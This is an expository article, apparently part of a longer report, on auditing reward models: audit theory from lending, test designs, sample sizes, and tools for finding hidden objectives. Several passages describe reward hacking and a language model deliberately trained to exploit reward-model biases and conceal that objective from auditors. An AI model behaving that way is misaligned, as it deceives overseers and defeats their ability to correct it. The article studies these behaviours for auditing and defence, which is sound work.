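These examples don't show how much time the names save, because none of the studies compared otherwise similar systems with and without them. People can also find an obvious problem in a reward model that gives only a single score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to overvalue apologies, and a policy that kept apologizing until training collapsed.

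The OpenAI signals were also easier to separate than ArmoRM's heads, which share a feature extractor. If several heads had learned to favor goblins, deleting the one with the highest goblin score would leave the preference in the others. Reducing that head's weight might not help either. Verma argues that adjusting the weights in the search agent's reward would only have moved the problem, because the agent could still have earned behavior points without being right.

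Removing a faulty reward does not undo what a policy has already learned from it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, deleted the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and employees who tested it in Codex found that it was mentioning goblins again. OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid them.

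## Which tests and what access would an audit need?

OpenAI's staff could trace the goblins because they had the separate reward signals, the training answers and the finished models. An outside auditor usually gets much less and has to decide what to ask for. Economists have studied a similar problem in lending, where a regulator can't take in everything about a bank's algorithm.

### A regulator who sees only a summary

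Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, describe lending as a game between a lender and a regulator. The lender builds a credit score from hundreds of variables. The regulator sets the rules but wants something slightly different from the lender, such as a smaller gap between minority applicants and everyone else. The full score is too complex for the regulator to absorb, so the audit summarizes it with a linear regression on a few variables.

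The regulator can allow only scores short enough to read in full, or it can allow any score whose summary has the coefficients the regulator wants. Under the second rule, the lender sets those coefficients as told and chooses everything else to suit itself.

Suppose f_L is the best possible score for the lender and f_R is the best for the regulator. If they disagree about what to predict, allowing complex scores is better for the regulator exactly when

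$$\min_{\beta} \mathbb{E}\big[(f_L - f_R - x \cdot \beta)^2\big] \;<\; \min_{\beta} \mathbb{E}\big[(f_R - x \cdot \beta)^2\big]$$

Here x is the handful of variables and β is their coefficients. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal score that a simple model can't express. A ban therefore makes sense only if the disagreement is harder to describe than the ideal score. Repayment may depend on many things while the disagreement depends on only a few, and a ban would then sacrifice more accuracy than the extra control is worth.

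The choice of variables for the summary also matters. In the paper's hiring example, a manager scores applicants on whether they have a degree and whether their résumé has gaps. Half have a degree and fewer have gaps, so if both count equally, degrees explain more of the variation in scores. A general summary would report on degrees. But if the company is worried about unfairness to women, and women have more gaps, the audit should report on gaps. Blattner and colleagues prove that the best summary uses the variables that best describe the disagreement, which may not be the ones that best describe the score.

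### What the credit data showed

They tested the theory on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender predicted repayment from 518 variables, and each summary used five. The general summary used variables that predict repayment, and the targeted one used variables that predict minority status, which they had estimated from names and addresses. The lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 percent. The gaps below are in percentage points.

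| Model | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

Both audited complex models predicted repayment better than the simple models and had a smaller approval gap. The targeted audit almost eliminated that gap, but that result depends partly on the 85 percent cut-off, because the two groups' average scores still differed by 4.0 points.

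In a second test, the regulator cared only about losses in a recession. The audited complex models again served the regulator better than the simple ones, but the targeted summary was only slightly better than the general one (an error of 0.1555 against 0.1564). On the lender's own objective, using the paper's weights for good and bad times, the audited complex models had errors of about 0.130, compared with about 0.123 for the lender's preferred simple model. The claim that everyone benefits is therefore better supported by the fairness test than by the recession test.

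### From lenders to reward models

Five variables can't describe a good chatbot answer, but a few might be enough to describe a suspected fault, such as a reward for flattery. By the credit study's reasoning, banning opaque reward models would have large drawbacks, and it would be more useful to audit them for the suspected fault.

A list of named components is closer to the general summary. ArmoRM's 19 names come from the columns of existing datasets, and none of them refers to flattery. An auditor who suspects flattery would learn more by measuring it in a set of answers and regressing the final score on it, as Revel and colleagues did with their 19 text features. That regression lets the auditor choose the variables instead of relying on the components the developer chose.

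The comparison with lending is weaker in other ways. The theory assumes that the auditor knows where the two sides disagree, but OpenAI had no interest in goblins, and nobody would have thought to look for them. A targeted audit therefore does little to test the completeness claim. A lending regulator can also check credit scores against actual repayments, but an auditor of a reward model first has to decide whose ratings to trust.

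The biggest difference is that, after the audit, a lender scores people who have already applied, whereas a policy in training can exploit anything the summary leaves out. An error too small to matter on average can therefore become important.

Blattner and colleagues also consider penalizing lenders for bad outcomes. Such penalties come late and can punish a lender for bad luck, so the paper recommends combining them with checks before deployment. The same combination would suit a reward model, with checks on its scores before training and on the trained policy afterwards.

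### A test for each claim

The table lists a test that could refute each of the five claims and the access it requires.

| Claim | Test that could refute it | Access needed | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Recompute the final score for answers the auditor wrote | Final scores, component scores, weights and any corrections | Whether training used this same model |
| Naming | Edit an answer to change only the named quality, or everything except it, and compare the component with independent ratings | Component scores, plus training labels and rubrics to explain a failure | Kinds of answers not in the test |
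| Weighting | For many answers to one prompt, measure how much of the variation in the final score each component causes | Component scores, weights and the code that feeds the reward into training | Prompts not in the sample |
| Completeness | Change something unnamed, confirm with raters that the named qualities stayed the same, and see whether the final score moves | Final scores | Every influence that nobody tried |
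| Outcome | Compare the policy's answers before and after training | The trained policy and its starting version | Other policies and longer training |

An auditor can sometimes answer a question from the training labels and rubrics before running any tests, as with ArmoRM's readability head, which learned from ratings of code. The training code matters for the weighting claim because standardizing the rewards can change how much each one counts, as in the CONCUR example. With access to the full network, an auditor can also run causal tests on internal features.

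Final scores are the easiest thing for a developer to share, and they are enough for a useful audit. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 26 reward models, including ArmoRM, using final scores. They calculated the probability that each model gave to the better answer in each pair, then altered the pairs in ten ways and measured how far that probability fell. Five changes affected the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five affected the answers, such as synonyms, extra length or a translation.

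The paper tested whether the measured drops could be due to chance by repeatedly flipping their signs at random. If a change has no effect on average, drops and rises of the same size should be equally likely, so the real average should look like the randomized ones. On chat prompts, none of the changes to the prompt significantly weakened ArmoRM. Rewriting the answers with synonyms lowered its probabilities by an average of 0.35 times the standard deviation of the drops, and translating them lowered the probabilities by 0.50 times. These two results are harder to interpret because the paper treats the rewritten answers as equivalent but also says that the changes alter their "semantic core". People would need to check that the better answer was still better after rewriting.

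Zang and colleagues also trained policies with ten of the reward models, once under normal conditions and once with altered prompts and answers. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the more often GPT-5 judged that the alterations had made its policy worse (the rank correlation with the policy's win rate was −0.88). This result is encouraging for audits based on scores alone, but the correlation probably overstates the relationship. The team chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, which tends to inflate a correlation, and used the same chat dataset for the audit and the training.

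### Why the outcome claim needs new answers

Even unlimited testing on a fixed set of answers can't establish that a developer has corrected a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves this for every score calculated from such a set, even if the auditor knows the true quality of each answer. A successful correction, one that moves the problem elsewhere and one that goes too far can all produce the same results on the set, and differ only on the new answers that a policy writes after training.

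ArmoRM's designers fitted its length correction to UltraFeedback, so checking for length bias on that dataset would produce a good result by construction.

The paper also demonstrates the problem in training. The team trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Reward-V2 and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. With the penalty, answers became shorter as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. An auditor who checked only length would have missed both of these side effects. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not shift, so the penalty had caused the changes.

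None of the 30 published fixes in the team's survey came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each fix with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence, flattery and correctness. Best-of-n sampling is acceptable for these tests, so an outside auditor can run them without access to the developer's policy. The auditor can generate answers with any open language model, submit them for scoring and study the highest-scoring ones. Best-of-n sampling optimizes less strongly against the reward model than reinforcement learning does, so passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one.

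### How many pairs to test

When an auditor measures how often a head ranks pairs correctly, the 95 percent margin of error is about

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of pairs. The unreviewed audit of ArmoRM's 19 heads used 65 percent accuracy as its passing mark, with samples that included 800 pairs for one test and 200 for another. These are the margins for a head that scores 65 percent:

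| Pairs | Margin for one head | Margin when testing 19 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | ±15.8 points | ±24.2 points |
| 200 | ±6.6 points | ±10.1 points |
| 800 | ±3.3 points | ±5.1 points |

With 35 pairs, the true accuracy could be from 49 to 81 percent, so the auditor couldn't rule out that it was no better than guessing. With 800 pairs, the range narrows to about 62 to 68 percent.

The last column is wider because testing many heads creates more chances for a false alarm. If every head is sound and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a fault, the chance of at least one false alarm in 19 independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 percent. ArmoRM's heads are correlated, so false alarms would tend to occur together and the chance of at least one would usually be lower, but the expected number would still be 0.95. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent by 19 and flag a head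 only when its p-value is below 0.26 percent.

That remedy makes real faults easier to miss. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The auditor sorts the 19 p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 × 1/19, the second with 0.05 × 2/19 and so on, and then flags every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. Zang and colleagues use a version of this procedure. They test 26 models on ten changes, which makes 260 tests for each type of prompt. Without a correction, about 13 of these would be false alarms even if no model had a weakness.

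An auditor also needs enough data to detect a fault. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends choosing the smallest effect that matters before the audit and calculating the sample size from it. An auditor who uses a smaller sample and finds nothing should report the test as underpowered. For example, if a head's true accuracy is 70 percent, an auditor needs about 700 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it differs from 65 percent. A strict correction for testing 19 heads raises that to about 1,300 pairs per head. If every head needs its own pairs, the audit needs roughly 25,000 human judgments.

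Comparing two heads on the same pairs requires a different calculation, because only the pairs on which they disagree provide information. In the forum audit, the supposed safety head beat the helpfulness head by eight pairs out of 200 on a test of helpfulness. If they disagreed on 40 pairs, the safety head was right on 24 and the helpfulness head on 16. Two equally good heads would split at least that unevenly about 27 percent of the time.

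Larger samples reduce only random error, so they don't help if the pairs are of the wrong kind or the raters share a bias. Repeating an audit run by a language model has the same limitation. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an automated auditor reported a bias in favor of nuclear energy in about a quarter of its sessions, although the researchers had planted no such bias. If any positive session counted as a finding, ten sessions would have about a 94 percent chance of producing this false alarm.

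### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people can find a hidden objective without knowing what to look for. They trained a language model to exploit supposed biases of reward models, then trained it to conceal this. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes 52 planted false beliefs, including one that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that examined the model found its objective.

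This audit examined a policy, and the reward-model biases were invented. It is still relevant to the outcome claim because it shows that people can sometimes work out what a policy is pursuing even after it has been trained to hide it. With only four teams, the success rate is very uncertain.

Later studies give a better idea of which kinds of access help. *Diff Mining* compares a model's scores for possible next words before and after fine-tuning. On the 2025 model, it picked out words including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the false beliefs. An auditor needs both versions of the model to do this, so later checks are harder if the developer deletes the starting version.

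*AuditBench* compares tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or inventing citations. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. With the best tool, this rose to 58.0 percent. In that tool, a second language model writes varied openings, and the model being audited continues them outside the chat format. Most chat products don't allow prompting outside the chat format, but it doesn't require access to the network's internals.

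The five tools that read or changed internal states raised the average success rate only from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, and lowered it by more than three points on models with stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence or followed false leads. A stronger investigator might do better, so these results are weak evidence against giving auditors internal access. They do suggest that auditors should ask for both the model's weights and flexible ways to query it.

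Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. When models had been trained on examples of the behavior and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditor who finds nothing in a real policy can't know which of these test models the policy most resembles.

### Training an auditor on real outcomes

A more direct audit is possible for robots, because a program can measure the results of their actions. In Kong, Xu and colleagues' *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), a video model predicts what an action will look like. A reward model then gives the predicted video a total score and rates it on five named qualities: task progress, goal correctness, manipulation quality, safety and stability. Researchers compare the scores with what happened when the robot carried out the action.

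The training and evaluation data contain 32,000 pairs of predicted videos and actual runs, all in simulation. A separate network, the auditor, learned to recognize actions that the reward model rated highly but that turned out badly. Its inputs include the total score, the five ratings and their uncertainty.

In a test on new data, the reward model recommended 310 replacements for existing actions, and 219 of them were worse than the originals. The auditor had an AUC of 0.77 for identifying the 23 replacements that the reward model had overrated most seriously. Seriously overrated replacements made up 22.6 percent of the fifth that the auditor ranked riskiest and 1.6 percent of the fifth it ranked safest. The full method, which used the auditor and required a minimum predicted improvement, made 111 replacements, of which 59 were worse than the originals.

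Policies trained on actions selected with the auditor succeeded in 76.25 percent of simulated trials, compared with 74.78 percent without the auditor and 73.25 percent with the original actions. On a real robot, the method chose 42 clean runs out of 60, compared with 35 for the reward model alone. The real-robot test used videos of actual runs, so it doesn't measure how well the auditor judges predicted runs.

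The study also gives some evidence that named components are useful. The success rate was 76.25 percent when the reward model predicted the five qualities along with a total score, and 74.57 percent when the same process used only a total score. Some of the improvement may have come from better total scores, since learning the five qualities also made the reward model slightly better at ranking actions. The total comes from its own output layer and is not a sum of the five ratings, so the ratings don't explain it exactly.

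Developers could train a similar auditor for chatbot answers with measurable results, such as code that passes or fails its tests. For a poem or personal advice, the auditor would have to learn from people's judgments, so developers would again face the problem of validating the labels.

### What outsiders can see

Researchers have tested ArmoRM so often because anyone can download it. Leading laboratories mostly don't publish the reward models they use to train their products, and Nadaf points out that tools for examining a network's weights can't be used on those models. In 2023, Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* called on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to let researchers submit answers and see the scores. The post suggested that companies might fear making their models easier to copy, but argued that a reward model seemed less commercially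 sensitive than the language model.

*Annex XI* (2024) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to record their training methods, their main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning, a full record would describe the reward. But the provision doesn't mention reward models, component weights or grading instructions, so a provider might try to satisfy it with a paragraph about helpfulness and safety.

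Outsiders would not necessarily see even that paragraph. Providers must give this documentation to the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, when it asks, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies that build the model into their own products receive a separate set of information, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. Neither route gives independent researchers access to the documentation.

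In the United States, the bank guidance in SR 26-2 doesn't cover chatbot training. House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation", in July 2026. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the bill and an October Reuters report on a dispute over how much of such evaluations to make public.

Without a legal right to access, auditors depend on what companies agree to share. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors at least be able to query a company's AI systems freely, with generous limits on the number of requests. They also want auditors to see incident reports, internal risk assessments and records of decisions, and to interview staff. For a reward model, auditors could use such records to learn why developers changed a weight or ignored a warning. To limit leaks, a company could divide the work among several auditors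 or have them work inside a secure computing environment.

An auditor's access should also determine how strong a conclusion they can give. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies a rule from professional auditing that an auditor with less than a minimum level of access can offer only "limited assurance". An auditor who sees only final scores could still refute the completeness claim with one well-checked counterexample. But if they found no fault, they should report that the components, the weights and the trained policy remain untested.
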